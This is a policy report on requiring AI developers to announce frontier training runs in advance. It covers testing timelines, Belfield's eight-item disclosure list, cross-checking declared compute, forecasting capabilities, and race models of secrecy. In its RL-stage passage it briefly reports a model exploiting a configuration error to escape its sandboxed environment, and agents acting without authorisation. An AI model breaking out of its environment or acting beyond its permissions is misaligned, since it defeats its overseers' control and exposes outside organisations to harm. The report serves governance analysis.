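# Advance disclosure of plans to train frontier AI models

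## What it means to announce a training run in advance

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI models by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, and then until it completes tasks well. A frontier training run is the training of a model that its developer expects to match or exceed the most capable existing models. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Some lawmakers have created legal duties for runs above a threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP.

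Advance disclosure means the developer tells someone outside the company about a training run before it starts, or at least before it ends. The developer may give little more than a date and a size, or may also describe the capabilities it expects the model to have. Supporters think governments, researchers and ordinary institutions could use the time to prepare. How much time they would have, and how much anyone can know about a model before it exists, depends on how developers make these models.

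### From the decision to the release

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Outsiders can reconstruct the month before the release in some detail but very little of the earlier development, so any account of the early stages has to rely on figures for frontier models in general.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the main design choices a developer makes at the start of a project: how many layers the model will have, which dataset it will learn from, and how many times it will go over each piece of data. These choices largely determine how much computation the training run will need, so the developer knows its approximate size before training starts. The developer can also train small versions first and extrapolate from them.

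Next, the developer needs chips, often thousands of them, linked together in a large data centre. Developers seldom publish how far ahead they reserve chips for a particular model. They can also add newly bought chips to a run already in progress, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Someone watching data centre construction can therefore tell that a company is preparing for something large, but not which model it plans to train or when the run will start.

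In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns from very large datasets. Around 2024, a large run such as Meta's Llama 3 took up to about 90 days. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Extrapolating at that rate, 90 days in 2024 would become nearly six months in 2026 (90 × 1.4² ≈ 176 days), though this is not a measurement of any current model.

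The growth in run length has a limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and must choose how early to start. A run of T years gets T years of computing but uses the hardware and methods available on its first day. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3 each year and hardware by 1.35, or roughly 4.05 together, so the value of the run is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T). This peaks at T = 1/ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest worthwhile run is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects frontier developers to reach the limit around 2027. So a notice sent on the first day of pretraining gives perhaps nine months of warning at most, plus the time taken by later stages.

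In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage that follows, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks well. Few figures are available for how long this stage typically lasts. OpenAI gives its models browsers and coding tools during training, and it had replaced the live internet with a stored copy of the web. On 20 September 2026, a model exploited a configuration error and got out of that closed environment. OpenAI paused frontier training and restarted its RL work on 1 October, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

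A developer also uses a new model internally before releasing it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment, and that a model can be stolen before its release. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* predicts a wider gap between internal and public models, since a company whose model speeds up its own research has a strong reason to keep that model to itself. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap would leave society less able to understand the technology and react to it. Both pieces reason from incentives and don't measure how long companies now hold models back.

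Outside testers usually get access to a model at the very end of its development. METR, which tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, received its first copy of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. That appears to be the longest documented window among the recent models listed in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, who had an AI model gather the figures and then spot-checked them.

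| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many companies do not disclose how long their testers had, so these cases may not represent the industry. Still, even specialists with a relationship to the developer tend to get access to a model only days or weeks before release. Most other people, apart from those who follow executives' hints, learn about the model on the day it is released.

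### Notice, access, incident reports and approval

A training notice is information about a training run that a developer gives to outsiders before or during the run. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the US government of plans to train the most powerful models. AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, now marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

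Three other arrangements often come up in the same discussions, and they do different jobs.

Pre-release access lets an outsider test a finished or nearly finished model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers may also ask officials whether a model still "under development" is powerful enough to fall within the scheme. A company that asked early enough would in effect be giving notice of a training run, but the order doesn't require it to ask.

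An incident report comes after something has gone wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. Those organisations could look for damage and repair it, but they had no chance to prepare for that event.

An approval regime forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them. A developer that gives notice of a training run can proceed without waiting for permission. American politicians have treated this difference as important, and the 2026 order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. A cautious developer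 might still worry that an authority that knows about every run will eventually want to decide whether some of them go ahead.

### Who would prepare, and for what

Advance notice is most directly useful to evaluators, because they have to build their tests. METR wrote in its GPT-5 report that developers would ideally assess dangerous abilities before or during training and adapt the assessment to their training plans. In early 2026 Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment, because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. A few months' notice might have let it start sooner, at least on the experiments that did not depend on seeing the model first.

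Cyber agencies prepare by finding and fixing weaknesses in software before a stronger model helps attackers exploit them. The 2026 order assigns this work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and others, and it creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It also names the operators of rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital with two IT staff can do little with a FLOP count, so someone has to work out for it which systems to update and by when.

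Notice of a training run may come too late for schools and employment services. A school might want to know which coursework a new model could complete by the next examination season, and an employment service might want to know which occupations to watch. But curricula and retraining programmes can easily take longer to change than the nine months or so of a long pretraining run. The effects also depend on the model's price and how quickly employers adopt it, which the developer does not know when training starts. Regular measurements of what AI systems are doing in the economy would probably be more useful to these institutions than notice of a single run.

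### From notice to preparedness

For a notice to do any good, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The developer sends the notice.
2. The notice reaches someone able to act.
3. The recipient understands it.
4. The recipient has the time and capacity to act.
5. The action reduces harm.

If any step fails, the announcement doesn't serve its purpose, so the whole process can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. For example, if each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, given that the previous ones had succeeded, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

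A developer may fail to give advance notice because it prefers secrecy, or because nobody can tell beforehand whether a planned model counts as a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want the definition to depend on what a developer knows before training, such as data, algorithms and computing power, rather than on how the finished model performs. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, but it is an imperfect guide because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less of it.

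Even after a developer announces a training run, the notice may not reach the officials who need it. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, describe a government that funds a measurement body which "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". A training notice could end up in such a body, and secrecy makes it more likely that the notice goes no further. Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to show sensitive details to only a small number of people. This is sensible protection against spies and rivals, but it also leaves fewer people who might warn a hospital, for example.

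Experts disagree most about how well an advance notice can help people understand what a model will be able to do. Whittlestone and Clark point to a direct relationship, for language models, between the computing power used to train a system and its potential for benefit and harm. If so, a figure in FLOP is already a useful warning. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that testers may miss them even in a finished model. The two positions are partly compatible. A large run is good evidence that a stronger general model is coming, but much weaker evidence about whether it will be better at hacking, biology or persuasion, which is what a defender needs to know. Developers could learn more about this by experimenting on small versions before training and by testing the copies of the model that they commonly save partway through. A notice that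 the developer updated during the run would be more informative than one sent on the first day.

According to miclchen, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Most of the windows in the table are much shorter. Notice at the start of pretraining would allow much more time for evaluations, but it would not supply the engineers they need.

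Finally, the action has to work. Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, had a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Its developers corrected the root cause in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew that it created a vulnerability, but they did not release a new version at the time, so systems running the released version stayed exposed. Updated versions came out only after OpenAI found the flaw during its security tests that autumn and disclosed it, The Straits Times reported.

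### Where the idea came from

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments were repeatedly surprised by AI because they lacked timely information. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure and monitor the technology. Officials could then track where developers were using large amounts of computing power, which would give early warning of who was likely to produce highly capable systems. But they did not ask companies to disclose their plans. Governments would see roughly what an ordinary customer could see, with some room for companies to share confidential information about security threats. Since an ordinary customer cannot see a training run in progress, the warning would often have been indirect.

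The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed registration and reporting requirements that would give regulators a view of how companies develop frontier models. It also considered a development licence, which could oblige a company to assess risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the most dangerous activities, and they worried about burdening smaller firms. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94 per cent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before training. However, if a company keeps its assessment to itself, the assessment doesn't help anyone else prepare.

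In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues explored, among other policies, requiring both AI developers and cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to report the computation used in training. A regulator could then check one report against the other. The authors differed widely on which of their policies would be desirable, and they listed leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks.

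Three months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would stay below those thresholds. They would share details too sensitive for the public with trusted recipients such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, and none of them requires a company to announce a training run before it begins. Haydn Belfield, who helped lead the 2024 paper on computing power, has proposed that companies do this and listed eight kinds of information they should share before training.

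## The proposal to share eight kinds of information before training

Haydn Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) is a short paper on how the Seoul commitment to assess risks before and during training fits with the commitment to be open about doing so. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked what these commitments meant for the period before a training run starts. Earlier writers had addressed the question only briefly, so he proposed a list of information to share, as a starting point for discussion.

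### What Belfield expects notice to achieve

Belfield writes that, until recently, governments and the public first heard about a powerful new model when the company announced it in a blog post. This leaves governments always catching up, he argues, and they may overreact with a badly judged clampdown. Advance notice would give everyone the same basic awareness of what was coming. Testers could plan around the end of training, cyber agencies and police could prepare for misuse, and schools, universities and job centres could consider what to change. Companies should also want to avoid an overreaction, since it would be bad for them. But Belfield gives no example of advance notice having this calming effect. It could also do the reverse, since an official who hears that an enormous run is about to start may be more alarmed than one who sees the finished model.

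He also thinks notice would improve risk assessment and management. A company that predicts a modest model from an enormous run would need to explain the mismatch. If the training data include biological sequences, such as genetic code, evaluators can arrange for biologists to help. A cyber agency that knows when and where a run will happen can help the company protect it against spies and saboteurs.

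The other benefit he claims is predictability and accountability. Accountability depends little on forecasts, which may be wrong. A company that names its outside testers before training, and states how many weeks they will get, makes a promise that anyone can check at release. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. If a developer announced such a short testing period before training, the institute could object while there was still time to lengthen it.

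### The eight items

For each kind of information, Belfield asks who would benefit from it and what could go wrong if the company published it.

| What the company shares | Who could use it, and for what | Public or trusted recipients? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | AI safety institutes, to have staff free for testing; cyber agencies, to support the company; schools and job centres, to prepare | Left to weighing: rivals might change their own release plans |
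| Expected compute, in FLOP | Regulators, to see whether the run will cross a compute threshold; anyone estimating capability or emissions | Left to weighing: the figure hints at costs and performance |
| Description of the pretraining data | Governments, to judge biological or chemical risks and whether criminals could have tampered with the data | Left to weighing: companies guard their datasets |
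| Expected capability, and whether it approaches a risk threshold | Governments, to prepare for new abilities and risks | Left to weighing: rivals learn about performance |
| How the company will monitor the model during training | Governments and the public, to judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Public, without details that would expose weaknesses |
| The cluster's location, owner, energy source and computing power | Governments, to know about every frontier run on their territory and assess threats to it | Left to weighing, with full details for trusted recipients only if publication would add to the risk |
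| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Governments, to judge the protection against theft and sabotage and to offer help | A public statement that security is adequate; details for trusted recipients |
| Internal and external evaluators, with their resources and time | Evaluators, to plan their work; the public, to judge how rigorous the testing will be | Public |

For five of the eight kinds of information, Belfield describes the commercial worry and the public benefit and says someone must weigh the two. He would ask companies, researchers and civil society for their views, but he doesn't weigh them himself. This leaves much of the question in his title unanswered. A safety institute can manage with a confidential letter, but a job centre can prepare only if the dates are public. A company could agree to share everything on the list, send nearly all of it to one ministry and publish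 little beyond the names of its testers.

Belfield is more definite about security. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for AI models, and the highest requires much tighter staff vetting and restrictions on hardware and software than AI companies are used to. He proposes that a company state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which RAND level it has reached. The government could then see where the company needed help.

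He doubts that the cluster's location will stay secret. He argues that a cluster that draws one gigawatt is too big to be the best choice for running finished models, so people will guess that its owner is training a frontier model there. Satellite images can also show gas turbines on the site or a connection to a nearby power plant.

The list covers the data a model will learn from in pretraining, but not the tasks the developer will reward in the RL stage. This omission matters more now that developers rely heavily on later stages of training. A company that planned to train its model on hacking exercises for months could describe its pretraining data truthfully without mentioning them. The exercises should affect the company's answer about expected capability, but outsiders would have no description of the RL stage to check that answer against.

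### Checking the numbers against each other

Belfield suggests that governments check a company's dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability against one another. He relies on scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's size, its data and computation, and its performance. Outsiders can have more confidence in each figure if the four fit together, and can ask why if they don't. He gives no numerical example.

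Suppose a company declares a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and a pretraining run of 90 days. Real runs never reach the chips' full theoretical speed, because chips wait for data and for each other, so suppose that the company expects 40 per cent utilisation. The total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 3 days and 10^26 after about 29. If the company gave notice only when the run crossed 10^26, almost a third of the pretraining time would be over before outsiders were told.

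Suppose the company hides its schedule by declaring 45 days, but gives the true chip count and total compute. The run would need 80 per cent utilisation, about twice what a large run normally achieves, and a competent official would ask how the company planned to reach it. A false chip count can be even easier to spot. For example, 30,000 chips could not perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days even at full speed. A company might also understate the total, for example by declaring 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10^26. With the true dates and chip count, that implies 12 per cent utilisation, and few companies would pay for 100,000 chips and use them so inefficiently.

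Small falsehoods are much harder to catch. If the run will really take 97 days instead of 90, the implied utilisation changes from 40 to 37 per cent, which is well within ordinary variation. A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Many chips run about twice as fast in a coarser format, so an official who doesn't know the format could be wrong by a factor of two.

A company can also submit false figures that are consistent with each other. A developer with 100,000 chips could declare 30,000 chips, 90 days and 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an official would need evidence from outside the notice, such as electricity use, to discover the other 70,000. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the real cluster draws 140 megawatts and the declared one would draw 42, a difference that a power company would notice. Reports from cloud providers, which Sastry and colleagues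 proposed, would help in the same way where the developer rents its chips. Officials can therefore use the cluster's location and energy source, which may look like minor items on Belfield's list, to check the other figures against physical evidence.

Dataset size gives a weaker check, because very different sizes are believable for the same amount of computation. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it reads). By a common rule of thumb, a developer gets the lowest error for its computation with about 20 tokens per parameter. For 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, that means about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. But developers often train a smaller model on more data because it is cheaper to run afterwards. A model of 0.5 trillion parameters could use the same computation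 on about 100 trillion tokens.

This arithmetic does not measure capability. Two companies could declare identical dates, chips and datasets, yet one's model could be far better at finding software flaws because of its reinforcement learning stage. Better algorithms also achieve more with each FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so the same run a year later would be equivalent to about 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency. Belfield's comparison can expose a careless or isolated lie about the inputs, but an official has to trust somebody's forecast of what the model will do.

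### How well developers can predict a model's abilities

Belfield argues that companies should already have such forecasts because they need them to keep their other Seoul promises. The forecasts may still be inaccurate.

The most predictable quantity is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers usually describe it with a formula of the form

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

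where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, E is a floor that no amount of training can get below, and researchers estimate the remaining constants from smaller models. More parameters or more data shrink one of the two fractions, so the loss falls smoothly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that this works even for tiny models if researchers adjust the training settings thoroughly. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could find no reliable law. With 256, they got an accurate one. They still caution that small errors compound when someone extrapolates to larger models.

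A regulator cares about loss only because it is related to ability. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, end up with the same abilities, but say those abilities can be hard to predict. A developer may correctly forecast that its next model will predict text better, but not know what else the model will be able to do.

An earlier paper with the same first author, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), shows how large this problem can be. It re-examined 46 tests on which other researchers had measured models of different sizes. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, got worse with scale or suddenly jumped. The pattern could also depend on who ran the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning,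 one research group's models improved cleanly as they grew and another's did not, although several details of the two set-ups differed. These were fairly small research models, and companies have more data and better methods than academics. But small models are least helpful for predicting sudden jumps, which are what a notice ought to warn people about.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, are more optimistic. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pretraining computation would not exceed. They then checked these estimates against models released in the following months. On four of six tests, the share of models scoring below the estimate stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent. For models pretrained with 10^24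 FLOP, the estimate was 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A government that knew a model's pretraining computation could therefore make a reasonable guess about some of its abilities.

In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so the same amount of computation produced better results as training methods improved. Zhang and colleagues also found that models straight out of pretraining were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but well below it on hard mathematics and instruction-following. This suggests that the later stages of training add most where outsiders can predict least from pretraining computation. In their tests over time, Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of computation that earlier models had covered, to avoid extrapolation. This limits the method's use on frontier runs, which will often fall outside that range.

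It is also unclear how much the FLOP figure improves forecasts. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of predicting the best models' scores, using past results for 38 models. Their best method used the release date and had a typical error of 8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the best method that used computation. They suspect that the date captures improvements in algorithms as well as growth in computation. The test included few frontier models, so the difference may not mean much, but forecasts based on the release date don't require a training notice.

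Even a finished model's ability depends on the tools used with it. With a simple set of tools, Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve around 33 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The best public system using the same model solved 62 per cent. A developer forecasting before training would also have to guess what other people will later build around its model.

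Companies' own experience supports this. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the threshold at which the company requires its strongest safeguards. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the level after further evaluations. OpenAI may have had a private forecast before training, but any such forecast was apparently not firm enough to act on, because the company did not pause the internal work on Astra that fell short of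 its stricter security rules until after the August tests.

OpenAI has sometimes anticipated that its models would reach a capability threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology, it described the safeguards it was preparing. The threshold was easier to anticipate because OpenAI had already defined it and successive models had been getting closer to it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that how models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

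Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible and that surprises can happen during training, so his list includes the plan for monitoring. Belfield (2024) put it more bluntly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writing that "we often learn of AI capabilities only after the system is trained". The fourth item, expected capability, should therefore be a range with probabilities attached. An agency would learn more from "a one in five chance of crossing our cyber threshold" than from the name of a level, and officials could later check whether the company's one-in-five predictions came true about one time in five. The fifth item, monitoring, probably deserves more weight than Belfield gives it, since a mistaken forecast does less damage if the company shares test results every month.

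Few companies promise anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, quotes a developer that aims to share information with governments if it judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk. This disclosure would come only after the model exists. The review marked the developer down even for this promise, because phrases such as "may" and "aim to" gave it so much discretion.

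### How much work it would be

Belfield answers the complaint about paperwork by pointing out that companies already have the information, since they have to choose the dates, the cluster and the data before training. He argues that writing it down would cost a small fraction of the price of the run.

The arithmetic supports his claim. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the 90-day run in the example costs about $430 million. If ten employees who each cost the company $500,000 a year spent three months preparing the notice, they would add $1.25 million, or 0.3 per cent, which a frontier developer can afford.

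Some items on the list do require new work, however. A company that hasn't yet arranged outside testing would have to approach evaluators months earlier or admit that it had none. A serious capability forecast takes more effort than reporting a chip count. Plans also change. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back larger RL runs for longer, restarting one of them on 28 August, so dates announced in June would have needed correcting.

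McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, take the burden more seriously. They point out that developers train many versions of a model that they never release. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 at least fifty models could be classed under that name. Registering every experiment would waste a great deal of both the company's and the registry's time. This is a good objection to early registration of all models, but it is weaker against Belfield's proposal, which covers only frontier runs. Belfield (2024) estimated that a few companies would each carry out one or two such runs a year.

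Legal risk may be a larger burden. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a duty to disclose safety results could discourage some developers from testing thoroughly, because the results might increase their liability. A forecast could also increase liability. If a company writes in March that its model might help attackers, and an attacker uses it in December, the victim's lawyers may seek the forecast as evidence. That risk would give the company a reason to keep the forecast vague. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for developers that report in good faith, an idea they take from environmental and financial regulation. Belfield's discussion of the burden omits this problem.

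Kolt and colleagues think a government body that receives this information should be able to keep it secure, understand it and act on it impartially. They expect governments to need significant time and talent to build that capacity. The workload could grow if pretraining becomes less important. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the UK's institute might struggle with a "more diffuse and chaotic frontier". A small office can manage ten large training runs a year, but it might not keep up with hundreds of later training stages built on a few pretrained models.

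### Other designs, from private reports to permission

The framework from Kolt and colleagues, which predates Belfield's list by nine months, is much more restrictive about who learns of a coming run. Developers would give only governments information on current and upcoming training runs, including the computation, the data and the training objectives. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to any other developers that contributed reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues hope that this reciprocity will persuade companies to join and stop others from benefiting without contributing.

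Kolt and colleagues' design deals well with commercial secrets, and it covers the reward functions used in RL, which Belfield's list leaves out. But an independent testing organisation such as METR would not learn the planned dates unless the government or the developer chose to pass them on, and a school would not learn them at all. Kolt and colleagues also don't choose between having developers report a set number of weeks before deployment and having them report when a model reaches some level of risk. They offer more ways to deal with false reports than Belfield does. Regulators could fine companies for misreporting, approved auditors could look for it, and companies in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit that they get back by taking part in good faith.

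McKernon and colleagues proposed disclosure at a later stage. Developers would have to enter a model in a national registry before releasing it to the public, if training it used at least 10^26 FLOP or it crossed one of several other thresholds. They considered earlier registration but recommended against it for now, partly because the information would be less reliable. Before a model is finished, its developer can only estimate how it will score on a test. The evidence on forecasting supports this concern.

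Later registration provides better information but less advance notice. In the example run, a registry would receive no information during the 90 days of pretraining or the later stages, and it would never receive any about a model that the company kept for its own use. McKernon and colleagues admit that a model could cause harm before release, through theft or a loss of control during testing. They also note that American drug developers register before clinical trials begin and nuclear facilities register from the design phase, and they think governments should eventually get information about AI models during development. For now, they judge that this would require too much government infrastructure and cooperation from companies.

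The registry is easier to enforce than advance notice, though, because business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. An unregistered developer would lose sales as well as risk a fine. Nobody buys a training run, so advance notice can't rely on customers in this way. Belfield's 2024 paper suggests that governments could instead stop companies that ignored the rules from accumulating the chips needed for frontier training. Auditors could also look for undeclared runs. In one scheme, they would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. This could help detect a company whose notice is false but internally consistent.

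The same paper, which Belfield dated September 2024 but did not post online until July 2025, describes how requirements could grow from notice to approval. Companies would first tell the government about planned frontier runs. As models become more capable, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, in which the developer would argue that the training was acceptably safe and explain the expected capabilities, security and testing plans. Eventually, regulators could require developers to get their approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The run should not happen unless regulators were satisfied that the risks were low enough.

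A company might suspect that notice is a first step towards licensing, and Belfield, the leading advocate of notice, does set out a route from one to the other. He makes each further step depend on rising risks, however, and his 2025 list would work without any of them, so accepting the list doesn't commit anyone to those steps. McKernon and colleagues anticipated the same suspicion about their registry. They insisted that it was not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation and wanted it to contain no licence or mandatory standard. Still, a legislature could add an approval requirement to an existing notice system much more easily than it could build an approval system from nothing.

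Approval also requires a more accurate forecast than notice does. If a company underestimates a model's cyber ability in its notice, officials prepare too little, but they can adjust when the first test results arrive. A regulator must decide whether to approve the run before those results exist. It might permit a model that turns out to be dangerous, or delay one that turns out to be harmless while the chips in the example sit idle at a cost of nearly $5 million a day.

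## Whether disclosure helps rivals and attackers

Announcing a training run publicly may do harm, because competitors, foreign intelligence services and share traders can read the announcement. Belfield notes that rivals might try to beat an announced date. If they did so by skipping safety work, notice would increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

### Why knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous

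*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

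A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, the weaker team usually can't catch up by dropping its precautions.

Suppose e = 1 and µ = 2, and that team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.4, but each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. There, each team sets s = c/(en − e + 1), which is half its capability in this example. A chooses s = 0.8 and B chooses s = 0.7, so A wins by 0.8 to 0.7, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

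If both teams know both capabilities, A knows that B could score 1.4 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, A can have a safety level of at most 0.2. (In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.) A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 80 per cent.

Knowledge reduces the risk when the teams are far apart. If B's capability were 0.4 and A didn't know this, A would still choose 0.8 and the risk would still be 20 per cent. If A knew, it could take full precautions and still win, so the risk would be zero. With these settings, shared knowledge makes the race more dangerous whenever the weaker team has more than half the stronger team's capability, which happens in half of all races.

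The good and bad cases don't cancel out, because a team that is far ahead can't be more than completely safe. When capabilities are hidden, the winner's average capability is 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33 per cent. When they are public, the average over every possible gap Δ is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12,

or about 42 per cent. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. The formulas give different results for other values of e and µ:

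| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, skill matters little and the teams mind losing less. A team that knows it is behind is then less willing to take risks to catch up, and the leader can be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when µ and e are both low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

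### What changes when luck matters

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. Their racers are two states, and state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is low, luck matters a great deal. As m grows, the state with the higher score becomes almost certain to win.

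Suppose two states are level and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1. If m = 2, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If m = 10, it rises to 73 per cent. In both cases, a disaster becomes 10 percentage points more likely if that state wins, so cutting safety is much more attractive in the more decisive race (m = 10).

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore agree with Armstrong and colleagues only about some races. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. As decisiveness falls, states in a close race restore their precautions quickly if they can see each other and more slowly if they can't. Public knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness (m) falls below a certain value, which is 6 in the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. At that value, a lead of 0.2 gives a state a 77 per cent chance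 of winning.

It is hard to say whether the decisiveness of frontier AI, m, is above or below the threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology builds on an existing one, and most frontier runs do use methods that the companies already know. But no single run has ended the contest so far, since customers can switch when a rival releases a better model a few months later. Nobody has measured m for AI, so the theoretical models can't show whether a public notice would make developers more or less careful.

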